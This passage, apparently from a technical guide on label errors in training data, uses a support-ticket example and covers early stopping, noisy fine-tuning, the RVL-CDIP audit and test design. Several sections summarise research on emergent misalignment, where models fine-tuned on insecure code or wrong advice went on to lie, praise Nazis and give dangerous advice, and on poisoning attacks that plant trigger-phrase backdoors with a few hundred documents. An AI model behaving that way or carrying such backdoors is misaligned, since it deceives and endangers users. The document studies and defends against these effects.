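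A larger network showed the same two stages when trained on photographs of aeroplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. At first it reproduced fewer and fewer of the wrong labels, but by the end it reproduced nearly all of them.

The account explains why early stopping works. The builder regularly measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training, and keeps the version that scored highest. The validation labels can contain some random errors, spread evenly, because these don't change the expected ranking of the versions. But if they share the training labels' systematic errors, the validation score will favour a version that has learned those errors. The theory also supports keeping only the examples that the network fits well at the end of the first stage. Both results apply only to random errors.

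Both methods can harm coverage, because the rare examples that Feldman thinks a learner should memorise may also be hard to fit at first. A company that stops training early should check accuracy on stolen accounts separately, since the overall score may peak before the model has learned to recognise them.

### Random errors in language models

Language models also seem to tolerate a lot of random error in pretraining. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text in which up to half of the tokens it had to predict were random. They trained it for longer so that it saw the same amount of correct text, and had to use batches 12 times as large to keep training stable. Its logarithmic loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, an increase they describe as modest.

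The loss rose by 0.72, about what one would expect if the model had learned the language as well as before and had also learned that half of all tokens are random. Training with logarithmic loss reproduces the proportions in the data, so such a model would give each real token about half its former probability, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The model may therefore rank possible next tokens in almost the same order as before. But sampling tokens from these probabilities would produce output that is about half nonsense.

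The same reasoning helps explain a result from image generation. Peng and Jin trained image generators on CIFAR-10 with half of the category labels wrong, and used a separate classifier to check whether each generated picture matched the requested category. The share that matched fell from 94% to 41%, though the pictures looked about as good as before. A generator that reproduces the proportions in its data would draw the wrong category half the time, so about 47% of its pictures would match. An ordinary classifier trained with the same share of wrong labels fell only from 95% to 85%, because it outputs the most probable label instead of drawing one at random.

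Peng and Jin's explanation is that a category label gives a generator much less information than a long passage of text gives a language model. This may well account for the rest of the gap. The gap was larger on a collection with 100 categories, where the share fell from 65% to 17%.

The size of the dataset also affects how much error training can tolerate. On 100 categories from ImageNet, a classifier's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9% when half the labels were wrong. On all 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million correctly labelled images, accuracy did not fall, although extra training time may have helped.

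Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three older models on classifying reviews as positive or negative. The table shows their accuracy after training with different shares of flipped labels. The last column shows the effect of typing errors in the reviews when the labels were correct.

| Model | Clean | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% with typing errors |
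|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

With two labels, an error rate of 40% is close to the 50% limit, and all three models lost a lot of accuracy at that rate. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Typing errors hardly mattered. This was broadly true of grammatical errors too, and also held broadly for question answering and translation. A builder with limited time should therefore check the outputs before correcting spelling in the inputs, since real users will make spelling mistakes anyway.

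The choice of fine-tuning method can also make training more tolerant of errors. The paper cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that methods that train only a small number of added parameters were generally more robust to wrong labels than methods that retrain the whole model. They attribute this to the smaller capacity of these methods for memorising.

### When errors meet rare cases

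An error rate that hardly affects a common label can make most uses of a rare one wrong. Suppose 50 of the company's 10,000 tickets report stolen accounts, and clerks accidentally flip 1% of the labels between "Security" and "other". They will mark about 100 of the 9,950 ordinary tickets "Security", along with nearly all of the 50 real reports. About two-thirds of the "Security" labels will then be wrong, even though 99% of all the labels are right.

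If a kind of case makes up a share p of the corpus, the share of wrong labels among the examples marked as that kind is

(1 − p)η / ((1 − p)η + p(1 − η))

Exactly half of the labels for a category are wrong when the error rate η equals the category's frequency p. For stolen accounts, where p is 0.5%, an error rate of 0.1% makes 17% of the "Security" labels wrong, and an error rate of 4% makes 89% wrong.

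A learner can sometimes cope with this, because the mislabelled tickets are about invoices, crashes and everything else, whereas the real reports resemble one another. Nearly all the tickets that mention an intruder are still labelled correctly. The danger is greater if the learner memorises individual tickets, or if the company uses the "Security" label to select tickets. If the company gives those tickets extra weight to make up for their rarity, the 99.5 mistakes get the same extra weight. If it asks a language model to write new examples in the style of the existing ones, two-thirds of the examples being imitated will be wrong.

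A clerk can read all 149 tickets marked "Security" in about 75 minutes and remove nearly all the mistakes. This won't find stolen-account reports that clerks marked "other". If the labeling errors are random, there is probably at most one such report, but if clerks habitually mislabel these reports, there could be many. The company can look for them by searching the tickets marked "other" for signs of an intruder.

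The harm also depends on which ordinary tickets get the wrong label. In *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026) studied a simplified case in which each input is a list of normally distributed numbers and a flat boundary separates a rare class from a common one. They estimated the boundary's direction by averaging only the examples labelled as rare. If errors are equally likely everywhere, most of these examples can be typical members of the common class, which give no information about where the boundary lies. If errors occur mostly near the boundary, the mislabelled examples resemble real members of the rare class, and their average points in nearly the right direction. They proved that in this second case, under some conditions, the method needs about as many examples as it would with no errors, even if labels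 right at the boundary are almost random.

One proposal for handling evenly random errors is to train in two stages. The learner first finds the rough direction of the boundary using labels from careful annotators, who make mistakes only on borderline cases, and then refines it using the larger set with random errors. In the support office, the company could train first on a few hundred tickets labelled by someone from Security, then add the thousands that clerks labelled in a hurry. The proof covers only this idealised setting, so the company would have to test whether the order helps with real tickets.

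### Choosing a remedy

The company should start by sorting the mislabeled tickets in its random sample by kind of ticket and by the wrong label each received. If the errors are spread across both, they are probably slips. If they cluster, the company should draw a larger sample of the affected kind of ticket before it decides.

| Kind of error | Example | Do more examples of the same sort help? | What to do |
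|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips, large corpus | 4% wrong choices from a menu | Yes, about 18% more make up for it | Accept the error or collect more, use larger batches, and stop training early |
| Scattered slips, small corpus | 20% wrong in a few thousand tickets | Yes, but it takes about 2.5 times as many | Recheck the labels, or delete the wrong ones if every kind of case remains |
| Slips that swamp a rare label | 1% wrong where the rare kind is 0.5% | Only partly, because the share of wrong labels stays the same | Read every example with the rare label |
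| Confusion between two similar labels | Login questions marked as password questions | Yes, while the right label stays clearly more common, but at a high cost | Clarify the rule that separates the two labels and relabel both groups |
| A habit that affects a whole kind of case | Stolen accounts with a disputed charge always sent to Billing | No | Change the rule and relabel that kind |
| Tampering | Someone inserts false tickets | No, unless they come from a source the attacker can't reach | Trace where the examples came from and remove the suspect source |
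| Mistakes in the input only | Misspelled messages with the right label | Seldom needed | Accept them if real users make the same mistakes |

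## Wrong examples that change a language model beyond the task

All the damage measured so far was on the task itself, such as support tickets sent to the wrong team. But a language model can do thousands of other things, and fine-tuning it for one task changes parameters that it uses for all of them. If the support company fine-tunes a language model on example replies to customers, and many of them are dishonest, the model may also become less honest about subjects the examples never covered, which a test on customer replies would not reveal.

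### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their training set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers included no warning about the flaws.

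Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. In some answers it praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded most gibberish.

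They also trained models on two control sets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in a follow-up, *Conditional misalignment*. One set paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set produced broad misalignment on the usual questions.

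The second control shows that whether an output is correct depends on its input. The desired output, f(x), is secure code when the prompt is "write a login page", but flawed code when the prompt is "write a login page with a flaw that my students can look for". The same flawed program is therefore a wrong example in one corpus and a correct one in the other. A reviewer who saw only the code would find the same error rate in both.

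### Why a model learns more than the task

Examples of insecure code don't show a model how to answer questions about medicine or money. They fit a narrow rule, to write insecure code and behave well otherwise, as well as a broad one, to act maliciously in general, so which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether the customer requested a flaw. Suppose a well-meaning programmer leaves a certain flaw in 5% of programs, and a malicious one does so in 90%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds that its author is malicious by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If the customer asked for the flaw, both programmers would include it nearly every time, and the odds would hardly change. Fine-tuning favours changes that make the recorded answers more probable, though it doesn't calculate these odds. A general shift towards malicious writing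 makes unrequested flaws much more probable, but requested flaws only slightly more so, because they were already likely.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an explanation by Soligo and colleagues (2026) for why the model adopts the broad rule instead of the narrow one. They found that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, fits the training data with a lower loss, and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

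### Looking for the disposition inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones.

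They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They selected the 1,000 features that had increased most after fine-tuning. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they strengthened or weakened each one while the model was answering.

Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues think a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers makes it more likely to imitate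 the kinds who would give such answers, including the rest of their behaviour.

### How many wrong examples it takes

Wang and colleagues made sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and wrong answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for health and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5% were wrong, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

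Wrong examples can have effects that the usual questions don't reveal, so these percentages are not safe limits. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. When they added instructions that resembled the coding examples, the rate rose to 22.3%. The ordinary conversations had apparently taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation, but not in every context.

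Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also varied the share of wrong examples, but their summary doesn't match their results. The abstract describes a dramatic loss of performance on the task when 10% to 25% of the examples are wrong, while the results section calls the effect insignificant. Their figures for GPT-4o, fine-tuned on obviously wrong examples, support the results section:

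| Wrong examples | Poor or dangerous code answers | Poor or dangerous finance answers | Finance model's harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 22.5% |

The number of finance answers rated excellent fell from 89 to 16 out of about 100 after fine-tuning on data with 10% wrong examples. But Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct examples, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop. The paper's figures also need checking, because the table meant to show harmful answers from the health models repeats the finance figures. Two of the three researchers worked for Invisible Technologies, a data vendor with a commercial interest in customers worrying about bad data. The study is weak evidence for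 any threshold and no evidence that 10% wrong examples cause a collapse.

### How few correct examples reverse it

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model they had trained on insecure code on secure code instead, misalignment almost disappeared within 35 training steps of four examples each. The paper gives the total as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the original 6,000. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so it had lost the general misalignment without fully unlearning the original mistake.

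In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice caused misalignment again. The model may have been responding partly to the length of the answers instead of their quality.

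The usual questions can also miss misalignment that remains after retraining. Dubiński and colleagues retrained their insecure-code models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. This removed most of the problem in GPT-4o, which then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the instructions resembled the coding examples.

### Replications and rival explanations

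Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. The researchers also found features for manipulation, sarcasm and similar traits, and could induce or reduce misalignment by adjusting those features.

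Some models are much more susceptible than others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They calculated the change in each as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, or half of the largest possible increase. The average shift was 0.565 for the most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, and 0.001 for the least, Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not explain the differences. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only some parts of a model, had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture, so the model may not be immune. They trained each combination only once.

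Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona account. Its main finding is that the relevant internal structure can be identified before the model has seen any bad examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

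Both accounts could be partly right if fine-tuning strengthens existing traits, but mostly for inputs that resemble the examples. This would also fit Dubiński and colleagues' finding that misalignment sometimes persists only in familiar contexts.

The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests a third explanation, that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

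### Planted examples

The percentage of bad examples is even less useful when someone plants them on purpose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes the largest pretraining experiment of this kind up to that time. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included documents planted to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A few hundred documents were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Smaller experiments on fine-tuning showed a similar pattern.

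To see why the percentage is misleading, suppose an attacker plants k examples containing a rare phrase, and c honest examples also contain it. The share of wrong outputs among examples with the phrase is

k / (k + c)

This formula doesn't include the size of the corpus. If the attacker picks a phrase that nobody else uses, c is zero and the share is 100%. Fifty planted tickets make up 0.5% of a corpus of 10,000 and 0.005% of a corpus of a million, but in both cases every example with the phrase has the same wrong output. Clean examples without the phrase don't contradict the planted ones. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

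Unlike planted errors, honest mistakes usually increase in proportion to the amount of data. A clerk who mislabels 4% of tickets will make 400 mistakes in 10,000 tickets and 40,000 in a million, so a percentage describes the clerk's work well. The exception is a habit that affects every example of a rare kind, because the corpus then looks as if someone had planted the errors.

Planted examples are also harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the bad examples. They did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than most attackers would want.

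### Whether ordinary human mistakes have the same effect

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, language models were instructed to write the wrong answers, and the answers were all wrong in a similar way. Human mistakes are less uniform and usually much rarer. The evidence that they also cause emergent misalignment is mixed.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code with known vulnerabilities, incorrect maths solutions and a set of faulty questions and answers. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also often incoherent. The models that remained coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The faulty data was only slightly more harmful than good human data, and not consistently so. It also did not activate the toxic persona feature much. Wang and colleagues concluded that this was probably a different effect from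 emergent misalignment, though they did not rule out that human data can cause emergent misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of these human texts mostly made the models incoherent. After fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote on the same themes, up to 10.8% of a model's answers were misaligned, with little loss of coherence. This suggests that the subject matter alone was not enough to cause this misalignment. The web pages were not answers to users' questions, so the result doesn't show how fine-tuning on human answers that contain mistakes would affect a model.

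In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did find the effect with human answers. They fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to questions on a chemistry forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted answers caused more. Errors can't explain all of the effect, since even the highest-voted answers had some, but the difference suggests that poor answers made it worse. They report this result only briefly, so it needs replication.

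Scattered mistakes are unlikely to change a model much beyond the task, because a wrong choice from a drop-down menu isn't evidence of any particular character. Habits are more worrying, because a single trait can explain many wrong examples. If employees often promise refunds they know the company won't pay, a model can reproduce their replies by becoming less honest in general. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive, though not broadly malicious. The over-agreeable GPT-4o update suggests that ordinary users' ratings may also shift a model's general behaviour.

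### Precautions for fine-tuning

The support company should ask its model the same questions, unrelated to customer replies, before and after every fine-tuning run. It should also compare the answers with those of a model fine-tuned on good replies to the same customers. Without this comparison, it can't tell whether the bad replies caused a change or whether any fine-tuning would have done so.

The test questions need to cover several kinds of behaviour. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests isn't enough either. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on such a test, because their models gave harmful answers mainly to harmless questions.

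Some questions should also resemble the training data in subject and format, since misalignment may appear only in answers to such questions. The company will need many answers to find a rare problem. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, a sample of 100 has a 66% chance of containing none. The company would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If the company needs flawed examples, for instance to train software that drafts exercises for new clerks, each request should explain why the flaw is wanted. The explanation describes the task more accurately and can prevent broad misalignment, but it may not remove the risk completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code for teaching, then tested it on unrelated questions. When those questions came with a similar teaching request, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such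 effect. The company should therefore include the wording of its explanations in some test prompts, and leave out flawed examples that serve no purpose.

Finally, the company should record where each example came from and limit who can add examples. A rule that accepts any batch with less than 1% errors offers no protection against someone who needs only a few hundred documents to corrupt the model. If the company later discovers a bad source, it can use the records to remove that source's examples and retrain from a version of the model that had not seen them.

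## Testing whether the learned rule can be trusted

The usual way to test a learned rule is a held-out test. The support company sets aside, say, 2,000 of its 10,000 tickets before training, runs the finished model on them and counts how often its output matches the recorded label. A model that has only memorised the other 8,000 tickets will do badly, so the test shows whether the model has learned something general, but not whether it has learned the right thing from the corpus.

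### Why a held-out test misses the corpus's own faults

The 2,000 tickets come from the same source as the rest, so they have the same gaps. If the corpus has no reports of stolen accounts, being unable to handle one won't lower a model's score.

Systematic errors do more harm, because a model that copies them gets a higher score. Suppose clerks habitually send one kind of Security ticket to Billing, and this kind makes up 2% of the corpus. A model that routes every ticket correctly will score 98%, because it disagrees with those labels. A model that copies the habit and gets another 1.5% of tickets wrong will score 98.5%, although its true accuracy is only 96.5%.

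The model that copies the labelling error scores better than a perfect model whenever its other mistakes are rarer than that error. If the error affects a share η of the labels, a model with a true error rate of almost 2η can score better than a perfect one. Setting aside more tickets for testing only makes the estimate of this misleading difference more precise.

Inconsistent labels also distort the score. Suppose refund requests make up 10% of tickets, and clerks send half of them to Billing and half to Technical for no particular reason. A model that sends them all to Billing will be marked wrong on 5% of all tickets, even though the company wanted a single policy and would be happy with this one.

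### Checking with a different source

Reiter and colleagues advised against validating what software has learned from a corpus with more of the same corpus, "even if the validation is done with a held-out test set". Similarly, they advised that if a system's rules come from one expert, the builder should check them against a corpus, because a second expert is too similar a source. A third option is to test whether the whole system has the intended effect on its users, as the clinical trial of STOP did.

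A different source can expose mistakes even if it is imperfect, because its faults are different. For example, experts caught the forecasters' missing time phrases, and the corpus revealed the flaw in the meteorologist's spreadsheet.

Reiter and colleagues admit that a different source isn't always available. Their evidence also came from two small projects, where they could not measure how much a held-out test would have misled them. A much larger study has since measured this for a corpus of scanned documents.

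### An audit of 400,000 documents

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and résumé. The pages come from an archive that US tobacco companies had to make public because of lawsuits. Researchers normally train on 320,000 pages, validate on 40,000 and test on the remaining 40,000. The best published score is 98.8%, which suggests the task is almost solved.

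*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) reports an audit of the whole collection. The collection's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so before checking labels, Larson and Leach read 1,000 pages from each category and wrote down what they found. Some kinds of page appeared in two categories, and they had to decide which one was right. Cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned all cheques to "budget".

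Seven student volunteers then inspected every page over about two years. They marked each label as right, wrong or unsure, and the project lead reviewed every page marked wrong or unsure. About 10.5% of the labels were erroneous:

- 5.2% of pages fitted none of the 16 categories.
- 3.8% belonged in a different category.
- 1.5% fitted more than one category, although the format allows only one.

The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Many errors were also of the same kind. Of the 3,878 "letters" that received a new category, 84% were memos. Confident learning, which relies on a model trained on the same labels, estimated that only 2% to 6% of the test pages were mislabeled, while the reviewers found errors or doubtful labels on 11.8%.

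These figures depend on the new criteria, which describe what the categories contain rather than what a particular user would want from them. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the reviewers' agreement was 0.74, measured by a version of kappa for several raters. That is good, but some labels are still open to dispute, especially when the choice is between letter and memo.

### Test pages with a near-copy in training

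Larson and Leach also found that 35.2% of the test pages had a copy or near-copy among the training pages. They counted two scans of the same page, and two forms with the same layout but different entries, since layout largely determines a page's category. Their program picked out the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the images and text in detail. In a sample they had judged by hand, every match it reported was real, but it found only 83% of the real matches, so the true share is probably higher.

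Near-copies were most common among standardised documents, affecting 82% of specifications but only 2% of file folders. The overall rate among validation pages was 35.4%, almost the same as among test pages, so the copies are spread throughout the collection and another random split would not help. A builder has to find the copies, then delete them or keep each group of copies on the same side of the split.

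After correcting the labels and retraining the models, Larson and Leach left out the test pages with near-copies, and the models' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Most models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP scored about the same on the remaining pages as on the full set, so the drop probably came from removing pages that resembled ones the retrained models had seen in training.

### How the test favoured models that copied errors

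The reviewers gave 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages a new category. Larson and Leach examined how models trained on the original labels classified these pages. LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a page's words, their positions and its image, gave the old, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the corrected label 15.7% of the time. A much simpler classifier based on word counts, which had a lower test score, gave the old label 56.8% of the time and the corrected one 34.6%.

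The same 1,166 pages cast doubt on the published score of 98.8%. That score means the model's answer differed from the recorded label on 480 of the 40,000 pages. Even if all 480 were among the 1,166 pages given a new category, the model reproduced the original label on the other 686. If the corrections are right, those 686 labels were wrong, and a model that gave the correct category for all 1,166 pages could have scored at most 97.1%.

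Models reproduced the labels partly by using identification codes that had nothing to do with the type of document. The companies stamped these codes on their pages during the lawsuits, and about 92% of the collection has one. Pages with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same category, and a classifier that sees only the codes picks the recorded category 69% of the time. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the image-only models lost 12 to 18 points on pages without a single clear category, but only 2 to 4 points on the others. The models had used the codes mainly where the page didn't support the recorded label. After retraining on corrected labels, they lost at most 1.5 points when the codes were erased.

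### What the repairs changed

The table shows four of the models. For the second column of figures, Larson and Leach corrected the test labels and removed pages without one clear category, but did not change the model. For the third, they also retrained the model on corrected labels. For the column with all repairs, they also removed identification codes from training and testing, and dropped test pages with a known near-copy.

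| Model | Original labels | Corrected test | Corrected test and training | All repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| DiT (image only) | 92.8% | 93.1% | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| BERT (text only) | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% |
| Word counts | 88.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% | 90.3% |

Retraining on corrected labels raised every retrained model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points on the same test pages. With all the repairs, the models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than they had originally. The change is small because wrong labels had lowered the original scores, while near-copies and codes had raised them. Adding and subtracting these effects would not correct an old score, because they overlap. For the retrained models, the result would be 1.2 to 1.8 points too low.

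The harm was much larger on documents from elsewhere. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 pages that belong to 12 of the same categories but come from public records and the web. Most are from after 2006, and many were never on paper. Image-only models trained on the original labels scored 16 to 28 points lower on these pages than on the original test. (The paper's list of contributions gives 14 to 28 points, but none of its detailed results is below 16.)

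| Model | Other sources, trained on original labels | Other sources, trained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 83.7% | 97.2% |
| DiT | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| BERT | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| Word counts | 84.6% | 85.7% |

Correcting the training labels raised LayoutLMv3's score on the new documents by more than 13 points, compared with less than 3 on the corpus's own test. But the retrained image-only models, whose training data still lacked modern documents, scored 9 to 20 points lower on the new documents than on the corrected test.

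### A test procedure

The support company should start with an independently labelled test set. It can draw fresh tickets from every channel, including telephone calls, and have people from Billing, Technical and Security label them using the written criteria. The labellers should see neither the clerks' original decisions nor the model's output, since either could sway them. The company should remove near-copies of training tickets, unless customers repeatedly send the same message. It should keep the test set away from the people who adjust the model, because if they try 20 versions and keep the one with the best test score, part of that score will be due to luck.

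Test inputs must be prepared in the same way as the inputs to the finished product. Larson and Leach ran four kinds of model on text from two programs that read scanned pages. Switching programs changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, far more than the difference between successive versions of some models. A company that tests on carefully typed transcripts of telephone calls, but will use automatic transcription in practice, may therefore get a score that is much too high.

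Next, the company should calculate a separate score for each kind of case, because an overall score doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one kind. LayoutLMv3 scored 83.7% on documents from other sources, but it classified only 16% to 31% of the 176 handwritten pages correctly, depending on the training run, and about 96% of the rest. After training on corrected labels, it got 93% of the handwritten pages right. The test set will need extra tickets of each rare kind to make such scores meaningful, so the company should weight each kind by its real share of tickets when calculating the overall score.

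The company also needs deliberately unusual test cases: boundary values, rare combinations, empty messages, tickets in another language, and messages that no team should receive, such as job applications. Someone should write down the desired output for each before the test, because a plausible answer is easy to accept afterwards. Larson and Leach assembled 2,915 pages that fit none of the 16 categories, including court filings and sheet music. When they set each model's confidence threshold to accept 95% of the new documents that did belong, the best of 13 models still accepted 59.5% of the pages that didn't. The company should not average such results into its overall score, because it chose these cases for being rare.

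To test consistency, the company can submit the same ticket several times, then resubmit it with small changes, such as an added "please", a spelling mistake, two sentences in reverse order or a different customer name. None of these changes should affect the answer. Erasing the identification codes from RVL-CDIP was a test of this kind, and it lowered the accuracy of Donut, a publicly available model, from 95.2% to 84.2%.

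Suppose the company writes five versions of each of 200 tickets, and the model gets 40 of the 1,000 versions wrong. If it fails on all five versions of eight tickets, it probably lacks knowledge about those cases or has learned a wrong rule. If it fails on one version of each of 40 tickets, it is reacting to irrelevant details. Accuracy is 96% in both cases, so the company should also report the share of tickets whose five versions all received the same answer. That share is 100% in the first case, provided the five versions of each failed ticket all went to the same wrong team, and 80% in the second.

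A model that sends everything to Billing would also be perfectly consistent, so the company should include small changes that ought to alter the answer, such as replacing "I changed my password" with "someone changed my password". If it fine-tuned a language model, it should add the questions from outside the task that can reveal broader changes in behaviour.

### Using corrections after release

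Testing continues once the software is in use, because people correct its mistakes. Each correction, like the forecasters' edits to SumTime-Mousam's drafts, can be used as a test result or a new training example. Reiter and colleagues suggested that a research project may eventually have to stop improving its system and use all new edits for evaluation, while a commercial project may prefer to use every edit for improvement. The support company could do both by retraining on one month's corrections and testing on the next month's.

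An edit does not always mean that the software made a mistake. The SumTime-Mousam team examined the edits to 2,728 forecasts from the summer of 2003 and found that some forecasters changed 4% of phrases and others up to 93%. Three of them usually replaced "easing" with "decreasing", which was only a matter of taste. Some also deleted "by midnight" at the end of a sentence, although the team had included such phrases on the advice of experts. If the team had retrained the software on these edits without asking about them, the software could have gone back to omitting those phrases.

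The company should record who made each correction and ask for a reason in a sample of cases. It can also give several clerks the same outputs to see how much their corrections differ. Clerks may leave an output uncorrected because they were too busy to read it, so someone should check a random sample of uncorrected tickets each week. A rise in corrections for one kind of ticket may mean that customers have started reporting something new.

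### The rule of three

Suppose the software passes every test. How low can the company then claim its failure rate is? If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

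Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With no failures in 300 tests, the failure rate is probably below 1%. A claim of 99.9% reliability means a failure rate below 0.1%, so it needs about 3,000 clean tests. (The exact method for confidence intervals gave a limit of 3.6% for no errors in 100 labels, rather than 3%, because it also set a lower limit and left only 2.5% for the upper one.)

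If the software fails a few times, the company can still support the same claim, but it needs more tests:

| Failures | Approximate upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed to support 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

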